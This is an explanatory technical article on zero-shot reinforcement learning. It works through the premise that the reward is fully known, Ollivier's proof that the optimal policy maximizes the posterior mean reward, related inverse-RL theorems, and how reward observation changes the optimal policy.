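# The assumption of a fully known reward in zero-shot reinforcement learning

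## How zero-shot reinforcement learning turns a reward into a behavior

Zero-shot reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a simulated body, before anyone has decided what the agent should do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer expresses one task as a reward and the agent improves at that task by trial and error, so a new task requires new training. A zero-shot agent first learns from experience that contains no rewards. A user then supplies a reward function, and the agent has to do well on it immediately. The usual definition, from *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022), allows the agent only "elementary computations" once it receives the reward, with no further learning or planning. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) explains that fine-tuning and planning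 are excluded because both produce behavior that the pre-trained agent did not already contain.

Recent papers often call such an agent a behavioral foundation model, a pre-trained agent that holds a family of policies and selects one for each task. In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) used one to control a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 degrees of freedom. They trained the agent in simulation, using forty recordings of human movement to keep its motions human-like. The physical robot could then, without retraining, follow a recorded motion, settle into a target pose or maximize a reward formula.

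### States, rewards and occupancy

A state s describes the agent's situation at one moment; for the humanoid, it includes the body's height, posture and velocities. An action a is what the agent does next, and a policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The environment's dynamics give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The dynamics stay the same from training to test, and only the task changes. The task is a reward function r, which assigns a number r(s) to every state.

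Rewards that come later count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less, and the return of a policy is the expected value of

r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + …

where s₀, s₁, s₂ are the states the agent passes through. The occupancy of a policy, d(s), is the discounted share of time that it spends in state s:

d(s) = (1 − γ) × [P(s₀ = s) + γ P(s₁ = s) + γ² P(s₂ = s) + …]

The factor (1 − γ) makes the shares add up to 1, because 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ).

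The return is a sum over time, but one can regroup it by state. Every visit to s at time t contributes γᵗ r(s), so all the visits to s together contribute r(s) × d(s)/(1 − γ) on average. Adding up the states gives

return = (1/(1 − γ)) × Σ d(s) r(s)

In words, the return is the reward averaged over the occupancy, divided by (1 − γ).

For example, suppose an agent on a clock face with twelve positions can step one hour either way or stay put. It starts at 12 o'clock, walks to 3 o'clock and stays there. With γ = 0.9, its occupancy is 0.1 at 12 o'clock, 0.09 at 1, 0.081 at 2 and 0.729 at 3. If the reward is 1 at 3 o'clock and 0 elsewhere, the average reward is 0.729 and the return is 0.729/0.1 = 7.29, which equals the discounted sum of rewards over time.

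*Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) relies on this identity throughout. The identity also explains why zero-shot learning is possible. The return depends on the policy and the environment only through the occupancy, and on the task only through r. An agent can therefore learn which states its policies lead to before it is given a task.

### Pre-training and the task vector

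During pre-training, the agent learns from a record of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier point out that with unlimited computing power, one could list every possible reward function up to some precision and compute the best policy for each in advance. That list is far too long for any real environment, so practical methods compress a reward function into a task vector z, a short list of numbers. Most of the experiments in their paper used 50 numbers, and the maze experiments used 100.

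Pre-training gives the agent a procedure for computing a short vector z from a reward r, and a policy π_z for every z. At test time, the agent receives a reward, computes z and runs π_z. There are many more reward functions than short vectors, so some different rewards must share a vector and therefore a policy. Ollivier sees choosing which rewards to group together as the central problem. Researchers evaluate the agent by its average return over a set of test tasks. They seldom know the distribution of those tasks beforehand, so training directly for the average return requires assuming a prior over rewards.

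Most behavioral foundation models build their policies on successor features, an idea that descends from Peter Dayan's successor representation of 1993. The method starts from a list of features φ(s), numbers computed from the state. Suppose the reward happens to be a weighted sum of these features, r(s) = φ(s)·z. The return of a policy is then the same weighted sum of the feature totals that the policy can expect to collect:

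ψ = E[φ(s₀) + γ φ(s₁) + γ² φ(s₂) + …]  and  return = ψ·z

The vector ψ holds the policy's successor features, which contain no reward, so the agent can learn it in pre-training with the same techniques that ordinary reinforcement learning uses to estimate returns. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) describes how the policies are defined. For each z, the policy π_z picks in every state the action with the highest ψ·z, where ψ is the forecast for an agent that continues to follow π_z. Because the forecasts and the policies depend on each other, training improves them together over many randomly chosen values of z.

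A real reward is rarely an exact weighted sum of the features, so the agent looks for the closest one. Over the states in some dataset it minimizes the squared error E[(r(s) − φ(s)·z)²]. Setting the derivative to zero gives E[φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ] z = E[φ(s) r(s)], and therefore

z = Cov(φ)⁻¹ E[φ(s) r(s)]

where Cov(φ) is this literature's shorthand for the matrix E[φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ]. This is ordinary linear regression and takes very little computing. If the reward does lie in the span of the features, the regression recovers the weights exactly, and with perfect training π_z is an optimal policy for r.

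Touati and colleagues show that two features, the cosine and sine of the position's angle, are enough for an agent to reach every position on a ring of any size. On the clock face, with angles measured from 12 o'clock and each position equally common in the dataset, a reward of 1 at 3 o'clock and 0 elsewhere gives z = (0, 1/6). The reward that this vector describes varies smoothly from 1/6 at 3 o'clock, through 0 at 12 and 6, to −1/6 at 9. It approximates the original reward poorly, but its maximum is in the right place. Walking from 12 to 3 and staying there has successor features of about (2.18, 8.44), which gives a score of 1.41. Staying at 12 scores 0 and walking to 9 scores −1.41, so the agent correctly goes to 3 o'clock.

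Successor features do not specify how to obtain φ. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, introduced the forward-backward method, which learns the features and policies together. It trains two functions, F and B, so that F(s, a, z)·B(s′) approximates the discounted time that π_z will spend at s′ after taking action a in state s, relative to how common s′ is in the data. The task vector is z = E[r(s) B(s)], and π_z picks the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z. The formula for z is the regression formula with B as the features, but without the factor Cov⁻¹. If training is perfect, F contains the successor features of Cov(B)⁻¹B. In the 2022 comparison, across 13 tasks, the forward-backward method averaged 81 percent of the score of an agent trained on the same data with the rewards included. It is less clear why the method works as well as it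 does. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, call its training objective and learning behavior "mysterious".

### How the agent hears about the reward

Both formulas for z need values of r(s), which users supply in three forms. One is a reward formula that a computer can evaluate on any state, such as one that rewards forward speed. The operator applies it to stored states from pre-training and averages over them; Li and colleagues do this with states drawn from their simulator's log. The operator therefore needs access to a set of states as well as the formula, and Rupf and colleagues note that the pre-training data may be proprietary or unavailable.

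The reward can also be given as a dataset of states labelled with rewards. Outside the maze, Touati and colleagues specified each benchmark task with 10,000 labelled states. They call this "few-shot" and use "truly zero-shot" only when the reward is given as an explicit function. Such labels are very easy to get in a simulator but can be hard to get elsewhere. If an agent sees through a camera, for example, someone or something has to judge from a single image whether it has succeeded. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) treat the need for a large labelled dataset in advance as a main difference from meta-reinforcement learning, in which the agent collects its own, much smaller dataset as it acts.

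The user can also name a goal state g. The expectation then has only one term, so z is proportional to Cov(φ)⁻¹φ(g), or to B(g) in the forward-backward method, and no states need reward labels. Touati and Ollivier extended this to simple combinations of states. To reach a target while avoiding forbidden states, they subtracted a multiple of each forbidden state's B from the target's B. The resulting policies succeeded in mazes, on a simulated robot arm and in the video game Ms. Pacman. A recorded motion can serve as a moving goal. The G1 controller sums B over a short window of upcoming frames, and *P-BFM* (2026), a later humanoid controller, averages B over at most eight frames.

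Whichever form the user chooses, the task description is complete before the agent acts on it, and rewards the agent receives afterwards do not change z. Ollivier stated this premise in February 2025, writing that the framework assumes the reward function is "instantly and exactly known" at test time. In the same paper, Ollivier proved that the best policy for a given z is the optimal policy for the average of all rewards that share that z, and warned that some real uses do not satisfy the premise.

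### Wrong, lost and unknown rewards

An exactly known reward may still be the wrong one. A user who wants the agent at 4 o'clock but enters 3 gets an agent at 3 o'clock. Grigsby and colleagues observe that reward functions are hard to design at scale and that imperfect proxies can break down under optimization pressure. Ollivier's premise still holds in such a case, because it requires only that the agent know r, not that r match the user's wishes. A zero-shot agent cannot detect the mistake, because it has no other evidence about the task.

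The agent may also receive the full, correct reward but lose part of it when computing z. Suppose there is a reward of 1 at 3 o'clock and another at 9. The sines at these two positions are 1 and −1 and the cosines are both zero, so the contributions cancel and z = (0, 0). Every policy then scores zero, and the agent has no reason to go to either reward. Touati and Ollivier acknowledged in 2021 that their method treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero. In their grid maze, with only 25 numbers in z, the agent often stopped right next to its goal. Di Ventura and colleagues call this reward error and distinguish it from the error caused by imperfect training.

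How much return the agent loses to the compression depends partly on how it chooses z. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, point out that a regression fits the most common states best. If high-reward states are rare, the fitted reward can rank them below states that are worth little. They prove that the lost return is at most the largest error in the fitted reward multiplied by the total difference between where the resulting policy and the optimal policy spend their discounted time. A badly fitted reward therefore loses no return if both policies spend that time in the same states, as they do with the smooth hill on the clock face.

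The proposed remedy starts from the regression and then adjusts z to widen the gap between the fitted rewards of high- and low-reward states, while staying close to the original fit. With the forward-backward method, this raised success on one simulated maze task from 77.5 to 88.8 percent but lowered it on another from 51.5 to 45.7 percent. The features, the policies and the agent's information about the reward all stayed the same. Some of the shortfall on the first task therefore came from how z was computed, and observing more rewards would have been an indirect way to fix it.

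An agent may not know r. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, 2026) gives direct user feedback and electricity prices as examples of a "black-box" reward, which the agent can observe only by interacting with the environment. Nobody can evaluate such a reward over a stored dataset in advance. In the clock-face example, the agent would have to visit 3 o'clock to find out that there is a reward there, even with more features or a better regression.

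When Touati and Ollivier introduced the forward-backward method in 2021, they wrote that if the reward is a black box, "the exploration policy has to be run again for some time" so that the agent can average the rewards it observes into z. The agent starts to exploit what it has found only after this phase. Bagot and colleagues quote the remark and object to the extra exploration. The exploration policy is usually random, so it may take very long to reach the relevant states, and somebody has to decide when to stop exploring. The exploration also isn't tailored to what the pre-trained agent can use. If the agent's features represent position but not speed, trying out different speeds doesn't help it choose a policy.

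## The proof that the best policy is optimal for the average reward

Ollivier writes the rule that turns a reward into a task vector as z = Φ(r). Given a prior over rewards, β, the zero-shot loss is minus the average return under that prior:

loss = −E_r [return of π_z on r], with r drawn from β and z = Φ(r)

To estimate the loss, one would draw a reward from β, compute z, run π_z from a random starting state, add up the discounted rewards, and repeat. A lower loss means a higher average return. Ollivier first holds the rule Φ fixed and finds which policies minimize the loss.

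### Replacing a group of rewards by its average

Many rewards share each task vector. Their average, with each reward weighted by its probability under the prior, is the posterior mean reward:

r_z(s) = E[r(s) | Φ(r) = z]

Ollivier's Proposition 2 states that the best π_z is the optimal policy for r_z. To prove it, start by sorting the rewards by their task vectors. Drawing a reward from β gives the same result as drawing a task vector first, with the frequency that β implies, and then drawing one of the rewards that share it. So

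loss = −E_z E_{r|z} [return of π_z on r]

The return of a policy is the reward averaged over its occupancy, divided by (1 − γ). With d_z(s) for the occupancy of π_z, this gives

loss = −(1/(1 − γ)) × E_z E_{r|z} [Σ d_z(s) r(s)]

The agent runs the same policy for every reward in the group, so it visits each state equally often whichever reward is the real one. When we average over r, d_z(s) is therefore a constant, and only r(s) varies. Its average is r_z(s):

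loss = −(1/(1 − γ)) × E_z [Σ d_z(s) r_z(s)]

The same identity, read backwards, turns the sum into a return again:

loss = −E_z [return of π_z on r_z]

Each policy π_z appears only in the term for its own z, so we can choose the policies separately. The loss is lowest when every π_z is optimal for r_z.

For example, suppose an agent can be in any of three states at every step, including the first, and γ = 0.9. Two equally likely rewards have the same z. Their values in states 1, 2 and 3 are (1, 0, 0.6) and (0, 1, 0.6), so their average is (0.5, 0.5, 0.6).

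| Behavior | Return if the reward is (1, 0, 0.6) | Return if the reward is (0, 1, 0.6) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in state 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Stay in state 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Choose state 1 or 2 at random at each step | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Stay in state 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Know the reward and go to the best state | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The best fixed policy stays in state 3 and earns 0.6/0.1 = 6. No fixed policy does better, because one that divides its discounted time among the states in shares d₁, d₂ and d₃ earns 5d₁ + 5d₂ + 6d₃ on average over the two rewards, which cannot exceed 6. Neither reward is highest in state 3, so the policy with the best average return is not optimal for either reward. An agent that knew the reward would earn 10, so giving both rewards the same z lowers the return by 4.

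### The average reward under a white-noise prior

To use Proposition 2, one has to know r_z, and that depends on the prior. Ollivier works it out for a prior that assumes as little as possible about the task. Under the white-noise prior, the reward at every state is an independent Gaussian draw with mean zero, and the probability of a whole reward function is proportional to

exp(−½ E[r(s)²])

where the average runs over the states in the dataset. Proposition 3 states that if z comes from the usual regression, z = Cov(φ)⁻¹ E[φ(s) r(s)], then

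r_z(s) = φ(s)·z

The regression splits any reward into a part that the features can express, φ(s)·z, and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the features over the dataset. If the reward is white noise, the two parts are independent and the remainder has mean zero. The remainder therefore averages to zero over all the rewards that share z, so their average is φ(s)·z. Ollivier also shows that z then follows a Gaussian distribution with covariance Cov(φ)⁻¹.

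This justifies the usual practice with successor features of fitting the reward with the features and then running the optimal policy for the fitted reward. On the clock face, the fitted reward for reaching 3 o'clock was a smooth hill. Under the white-noise prior, this hill is exactly the average of all the rewards that have the same z, so an agent that knows only z should optimize it.

The result also holds for other Gaussian priors, including one that favors similar rewards in successive states, provided that the formula for z uses the matching measure of distance between rewards. For the forward-backward method, the result implies that π_z should be the optimal policy for the reward z·Cov(B)⁻¹B(s). The method instead defines π_z through F, which gives the same policy only if F is trained perfectly.

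Proposition 3 fails if each task is to reach a single goal state. Ollivier points out that when the features take a different value in every state, each goal has its own z. Then z identifies the goal, so r_z is the reward for reaching that goal, which is generally not a weighted sum of the features.

An example with five positions on a line shows how the prior changes the best policy. The positions are numbered from −2 to 2 and are equally common in the data, and the only feature is the position itself, φ(s) = s. Then E[φ²] = 2, and a reward of 1 at position 1 gives z = (1/5)/2 = 0.1. Under the white-noise prior, r_z(s) = 0.1 × s, which is highest at position 2, so the best policy goes to position 2 and stays there. Under a goal-reaching prior, the five possible goals give z = −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Only a goal at position 1 gives z = 0.1, so the best policy goes to position 1 and stays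 there. Proposition 2 holds under both priors, but the two policies earn different amounts of the actual reward. If the agent starts at position 0 and moves one step at a time, with γ = 0.9, the white-noise policy crosses the goal once and earns 0.9, while the policy for the goal-reaching prior earns 9.

The experiments of Tu and colleagues are consistent with this argument. Their method adjusts z, with a setting that controls how close it must stay to the regression solution. Loose settings worked best on a maze task and a robot-arm task with sparse rewards, while tight settings worked best on simulated walkers and four-legged robots, which receive some reward in most states. They also compared zero-shot agents with an agent that was trained to reach goals and received the goal directly. Across nine sparse-reward tasks, the goal-reaching agent succeeded 37.7 percent of the time. The zero-shot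 agent succeeded 31.1 percent of the time with the regression formula and 39.1 percent with the adjusted z, using the same features and policies. Tu and colleagues attribute the gain to the ranking of high- and low-reward states and did not vary the prior, so the connection to white noise is an inference. Still, the regression formula did worst on the kind of task for which Proposition 3 does not justify it.

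### Sharp policies and narrow features

Every policy that minimizes the zero-shot loss is optimal for one particular reward, r_z. Ollivier calls such policies "sharp". If γ is close to 1 and the agent can reach the state where r_z is highest and remain there, it goes straight to that state and stays. Minimizing the loss does not make the agent more cautious or its behavior more varied when it is unsure of its task.

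Changing one number in the three-state example shows this. If state 3 pays 0.4 under both rewards, the average reward is (0.5, 0.5, 0.4), and staying in state 1 becomes an optimal policy. It earns 10 or 0 with equal probability, whereas state 3 guarantees 4. The guarantee has no value here, because only the average return counts and 5 is more than 4. When state 3 paid 0.6, the agent chose it for its higher average, and its safety was a coincidence. Randomizing doesn't help either, since a mixture of policies earns the same mixture of their returns and cannot beat the best of them. (A penalty on the variance of the return would change this.)

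The agent also has no reason to explore. Visiting a state adds r_z(s) to the expected return regardless of what the agent could learn there, because π_z cannot use the information. Ollivier notes that Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine found something similar in 2021 for agents that learn a variety of skills without rewards: each skill is optimal for some task.

So far the features were given. Ollivier then lets training choose the features as well, and under a Gaussian prior the result can be surprisingly narrow. With linear features, the loss becomes

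loss = −(1/(1 − γ)) × E_z [average of φ(s)·z over the occupancy of π_z]

Training can lower it by improving π_z for the reward φ(s)·z or by raising φ(s)·z in the states that π_z already visits. Ollivier calls this a "rich-get-richer" dynamic, in which the policy is drawn to states where a feature is already large, and training then makes the feature larger there.

Ollivier analyzes the case of a single feature and an agent that can jump to any state. When z is positive, the agent goes to the state where φ is highest, and when z is negative, to the state where φ is lowest. Both signs are equally common, so training keeps raising the highest value and lowering the lowest. The overall scale of φ makes no difference to the loss, and the other values become negligible by comparison. In the end φ is positive in one state, s₁, negative in another, s₂, and zero everywhere else. With values of 1 and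 −1, and all states equally common, the task vector is the single number

z = (r(s₁) − r(s₂))/2

The agent compares the rewards in two states and goes to the higher one. It ignores the reward everywhere else, however large.

This is optimal for white noise. In the clock face example, suppose the agent can jump to any of the twelve positions, and the reward at each is drawn independently with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With the cosine as its only feature, the agent goes to 12 or 6 o'clock depending on the sign of z and receives 0.33 per step on average. With a feature that is nonzero only at 12 and 6, it receives 0.56, which is the expected value of the larger of two draws. The cosine does worse because it makes z also depend on the rewards at eight positions that the agent won't visit.

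If γ is close to 1, the conclusion holds approximately in any environment where the agent can reach every state and stay there. The effect persists under a smoother Gaussian prior, but s₁ and s₂ are further apart because neighboring states have similar rewards and comparing them gives little information.

The two-state feature is nearly useless for goal-reaching, since ten of the twelve possible goals on the clock give z = 0. Ollivier concludes that anyone who finds such features undesirable must have tasks in mind that the Gaussian prior doesn't describe. One remedy is to mix priors. The zero-shot loss is linear in β, so training can alternate between steps for a Gaussian prior and steps for a goal-reaching one. Ollivier leaves open how much this would help. The forward-backward method avoids an explicit prior and trains its features to represent where many different policies lead in the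 long run.

### What the proof requires

The proof of Proposition 2 moves the average over rewards past the occupancy d_z(s), which is valid only if the agent behaves the same way whatever the true reward is. If the agent can observe rewards and react to them, as with the black-box rewards of Bagot and colleagues, its occupancy depends on the reward and the step is invalid.

The objective also has to be the average return. A policy's return is linear in the reward, so its return averaged over many rewards equals its return on the average reward. The average reward does not determine the policy's worst return across those rewards or its probability of reaching some minimum return.

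Finally, the prior has to be correct, because it supplies the weights in r_z. If the reward (1, 0, 0.6) in fact has probability 0.8, the true average is (0.8, 0.2, 0.6), and staying in state 1 earns 8. An agent trained on equal odds stays in state 3 and earns 6.

Proposition 2 describes the best policies, but training may not find them. In theory, how often each z appears in training doesn't matter, because each π_z has its own optimum. In practice it can matter, because all the policies share one neural network and a limited amount of training. Most algorithms draw their training vectors uniformly from all directions. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) shows that with many features, most of these directions give nearly the same return to every policy. It proves that the variance of returns across policies, averaged over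 such training tasks, equals the total variance in the feature totals that policies can achieve, divided by the number of features. If additional features add little new variation, the differences between good and bad policies shrink toward zero, and training noise hides them.

Bendib and colleagues instead computed each training vector as the discounted sum of features along a stretch of recorded behavior. This raised zero-shot performance by 20 percent on average across several environments and methods. An agent can therefore fall well short of the optimum in Proposition 2 even when all of the proposition's premises hold.

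Ollivier describes going to the maximum of r_z as optimal "only if no uncertainty exists on r" and the policies cannot be fine-tuned. Taken literally, this is stricter than what the proof requires. In the three-state example, the agent doesn't know which of the two rewards is real, yet staying in state 3 is still the best fixed policy. Ollivier also writes in the same paper that the result holds even if the computation of z is noisy. Noise makes Φ a random rule, but each z still comes with a probability distribution over rewards, which is all the proof uses.

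Suppose the two rewards in the three-state example have different vectors, A for (1, 0, 0.6) and B for (0, 1, 0.6), and an error swaps the vectors 20 percent of the time. An agent that receives A then has a posterior mean reward of (0.8, 0.2, 0.6), so it should go to state 1, where it earns 8 on average. If errors occur 45 percent of the time, the posterior mean is (0.55, 0.45, 0.6), and the agent should stay in state 3 and earn 6. The optimal policy for the average reward is the best one at either error rate, but training has to account for the errors. An agent trained as if A were always right would still go to state 1 at the higher error rate and earn 5.5 on average.

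Ordinary sampling noise in the regression needs no such correction under the white-noise prior. With many labelled states and independent errors of equal variance, the error in z has a covariance proportional to Cov(φ)⁻¹, as does z itself. The noise then scales down the posterior mean reward by a positive constant, which does not change the optimal policy.

The best policy for a given z may still be poor for the task. In one maze, Tu and colleagues increased the length of z from 50 to 500 numbers with the number of labelled states fixed, and success with the regression formula fell from 74.3 to 9.2 percent. At the same length of 500, adjusting z alone raised success to 79.6 percent, so the agent already had a policy that could solve the maze, but the regression did not select it.

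Ollivier's condition is therefore better stated as a requirement that the agent gets no further information about the reward after it computes z, or cannot act on what it gets. Under this condition, the optimal policy for r_z is the best choice. Fine-tuning on observed rewards violates the condition because it uses new information about the reward to change the policy.

### The same result in inverse reinforcement learning

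The idea of optimizing the average reward is older than zero-shot reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning observes an expert's behavior and infers the reward the expert is trying to maximize, but many rewards can usually explain the same behavior. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) dealt with this by starting from a prior over rewards and treating each of the expert's actions as evidence. In its model, the expert is more likely to choose actions with higher value, but sometimes makes mistakes.

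Their Theorem 3 states that for any distribution over rewards, the optimal policy for the mean reward minimizes the expected policy loss, which measures how far a policy's returns fall below the optimal ones. They write the returns of a policy from all starting states as

V = (I − γT)⁻¹ R

where R lists the reward in each state and T holds the transition probabilities under the policy. For a fixed policy, V is linear in R, so averaging V over rewards is the same as computing V for the average reward. Ollivier's proof relies on the same fact, with z in place of the expert's actions as the evidence.

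The theorem as stated is slightly too strong. Ramachandran and Amir measure the policy loss as the p-norm of the list of shortfalls from each starting state, and they claim the result for every p. Their argument works for p = 1, where the norm is the sum of the shortfalls, but it can fail for p = 2, where the norm is the square root of the sum of their squares.

Consider two starting states, X and Y, and two equally likely rewards, A and B. From X, the first option falls short by 0.9 under A and 0 under B, and the second by 0 under A and 1 under B. From Y, the option that is better on average falls short by 0 under A and 1 under B. The mean reward favors the first option from X, because its average shortfall is 0.45 rather than 0.5. With that option, the shortfalls from X and Y are (0.9, 0) under A and (0, 1) under B, and their average 2-norm is 0.95. With the second option, they are (0,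 0) and (1, 1), and the average 2-norm is only 0.71. The best policy for the mean reward therefore doesn't minimize the average 2-norm. This doesn't affect Ollivier's result, because the zero-shot loss averages over starting states, as the case p = 1 does.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the theorem to a robot that first learns from a human and then acts alone. They state explicitly that the robot gets no more observations of its reward once it acts alone. In their example, the robot helps to make office supplies without knowing how much the human values paperclips relative to staples. A paperclip is worth θ, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

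If the human first makes one of each, the robot infers that θ lies between 1/3 and 2/3, with a mean of 1/2. Making 50 of each is then worth 50 on average, while making 90 of one kind is worth 45. If θ is really 0.65, the robot would do better making 90 paperclips, which are worth 58.5. As with state 3 in the earlier example, the compromise is best for the average reward, although it isn't best for many of the rewards the robot considers possible.

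Later papers have used the result as a lemma. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward has the lowest expected regret. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) credits Ramachandran and Amir and extends the proof from finite to general state spaces, for bounded rewards. Its method trains a model to predict the reward in a state from examples of human behavior. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the conditional mean, so the model approaches the posterior mean reward as the data grow. An agent that optimizes the prediction then approaches the best average return possible given the examples. The same kind of regression could estimate r_z for any prior we can sample rewards from, even if r_z has no formula like φ(s)·z.

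In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Choi and Kim objected that the posterior mean can produce behavior that contradicts the evidence. They describe a chain of five states with a reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns to the left end. The optimal policy always tries to move right, and in the data, an expert does so in every state. Even when the prior is centered on the true reward, the optimal policy for the posterior mean stays at the left end if it starts there. Choi and Kim recommend using the single most probable reward instead, which gives the correct policy in this example. In a grid world with 36 unknown reward weights, this reduced the lost return from 2.21 to 0.16, but with 144 weights the reduction was only from 0.54 to 0.45.

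These results are consistent with the theorem, which concerns the average over the posterior and allows a policy to be wrong for the true reward. They also depend on an incorrect posterior. The expert in the chain example never makes mistakes, but the model allows for them, so the posterior gives some weight to rewards under which moving right is wrong. Choi and Kim show that the rewards for which a given policy is optimal are those that satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so the average of several such rewards satisfies them too. If the model had ruled out mistakes, the expert's policy would have been optimal for every reward in the posterior, and therefore for their mean.

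## What changes when the agent can observe rewards as it acts

Proposition 2 finds the best policy among those that behave the same way under every reward with the same task vector. An agent that observes rewards can do better. In the three-state example, the rewards (1, 0, 0.6) and (0, 1, 0.6) are equally likely, γ = 0.9, and the best fixed policy stays in state 3 and earns 6. Suppose the agent now sees the reward it receives at each step. It can try state 1 first. If state 1 pays 1, the agent stays there and earns 10. If state 1 pays 0, the agent moves to state 2 and earns 0.9 × 10 = 9, because it starts collecting one step late. On average it earns

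0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 = 9.5

An agent that knew the reward from the start would earn 10, so observing rewards cuts the regret from 4 to 0.5.

The average reward is still (0.5, 0.5, 0.6), but it no longer determines the average return. Under (1, 0, 0.6), the exploring agent spends all its discounted time in state 1. Under (0, 1, 0.6), it spends 0.1 of it in state 1 and 0.9 in state 2. Its average occupancy is therefore (0.55, 0.45, 0). Multiplying this by the average reward gives 0.5 per step, or a return of 5, which is 4.5 too low. The correct formula has an extra term:

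average return = (1/(1 − γ)) × Σ [E d(s) × E r(s) + Cov(d(s), r(s))]

For a fixed policy, d(s) is constant, so its covariance with the reward is zero and the formula reduces to the one in Ollivier's proof. The exploring agent spends more time in each state when that state is rewarded. The covariance is 0.225 for each state, and together the two covariances account for the missing 4.5.

### Why updating the average is not enough

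Recomputing the average reward after every observation and following the best policy for it does not change what the agent does in the example. The agent starts in state 3 and sees 0.6, which state 3 gives under both rewards. The two rewards remain equally likely, so the agent stays in state 3 forever and earns a return of 6.

If the reward in state 3 were only 0.4, the same agent would start in state 1 or 2, discover the true reward by accident and get a return of 9.5. Lowering the safe state's reward would therefore raise the agent's return, because the agent never considers what it could learn.

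The example is a simple bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and its choice does not affect which options it has later. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) studies a greedy agent, which always picks the option that looks best on the evidence so far. Its average regret shrinks to zero only in problems so easy that any algorithm that takes even minimal account of information would also succeed.

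### When the mean-reward policy is still optimal

The answer depends on whether the agent is still uncertain about the reward once it has z, and whether it can observe rewards and use them to choose its actions.

| Doubt about the reward, given z | Agent observes rewards | Is the mean-reward policy optimal on average? |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes, because the mean is the true reward |
| No | Yes | Yes, because the observations contain no news |
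| Yes | No | Yes, by Proposition 2 |
| Yes | Yes | Not in general |

Even when the user specifies the full reward, the agent may remain uncertain about it, because other rewards share the same task vector. Observing rewards as it acts can then recover information lost when the reward was compressed into that vector. If the agent has no such uncertainty, observed rewards can still help correct a badly trained policy, but they don't change which policy is best.

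*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that is uncertain about the reward and never observes it. The agent infers a distribution over rewards from expert demonstrations, then acts in an environment whose dynamics it does not fully know. The paper shows that the agent can replace the uncertain reward with its mean, as in Proposition 2, but may still need to explore to learn about the dynamics. In the paper's example, one door hides gold worth 10 and the other hides a tiger worth −100. The expert knows where the gold is and always opens that door. An agent that copies the expert without this knowledge opens a door at random and receives −45 on average. Listening at the doors gives a reward of −1, so an agent with perfect hearing that listens first receives 9 in total (all figures are before discounting). In zero-shot reinforcement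 learning, the dynamics are the same in training and at test time, so the agent does not have this reason to explore.

Even when the agent is uncertain about the reward and can observe rewards as it acts, the mean-reward policy may be optimal if exploring loses more reward than it gains. In the three-state example, trying state 1 first earns (1 + γ)/2 divided by (1 − γ), while staying in state 3 earns 0.6 divided by (1 − γ). Exploring is better only if γ is above 0.2. An agent with γ = 0.1 should stay in state 3 because it discounts later rewards so heavily.

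### Making the belief part of the state

To weigh learning about the reward against collecting it, the agent has to plan for changes in its own knowledge. The standard formulation, which Michael Duff developed in a 2002 thesis, adds the agent's belief b to the state s. The belief is the probability distribution over rewards given everything the agent has observed. *Complexity of stochastic branch and bound methods for belief tree search* (2009) calls the pair (s, b) a hyper-state. This formulation gives a Bayes-adaptive decision process, an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which actions change both the state and the belief.

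With an unknown reward and known dynamics, the value of being in state s with belief b is

V(s, b) = E_r [r(s) + γ max_a Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, b′)]

where the average is over rewards drawn from b, the sum is over next states s′, and b′ is the belief after the agent has seen r(s). The maximum is inside the average because the agent chooses its action after seeing the reward.

In the three-state example, one visit to state 1 or 2 settles which reward is real, after which the agent earns 1 per step, worth 10 in total. At equal odds,

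V(state 1) = 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 10) + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 10) = 9.5

V(state 3) = 0.6 + 0.9 × 9.5 = 9.15

The second line assumes that the agent explores right after visiting state 3, so even one step in state 3 is a mistake. The reward in state 3 is 0.1 higher than the average reward in state 1, but visiting state 1 raises the value of the agent's position from 9.5 to 10, a gain of 0.45 after discounting. *Knowledge is reward* (2021) explains that a value function that depends on the belief can assign a high value to knowing how to collect reward.

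If the agent never observes rewards, its belief cannot change, so b′ always equals b. The average over rewards then affects only r(s), and the equation becomes the ordinary one for the mean reward. Proposition 2 is this special case.

*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) describes the solution of such a process as the best course of action for an agent with the given prior. This solution does at least as well on average as the mean-reward policy, because the agent could ignore its observations and follow that policy. As with Proposition 2, this holds only if the prior is correct.

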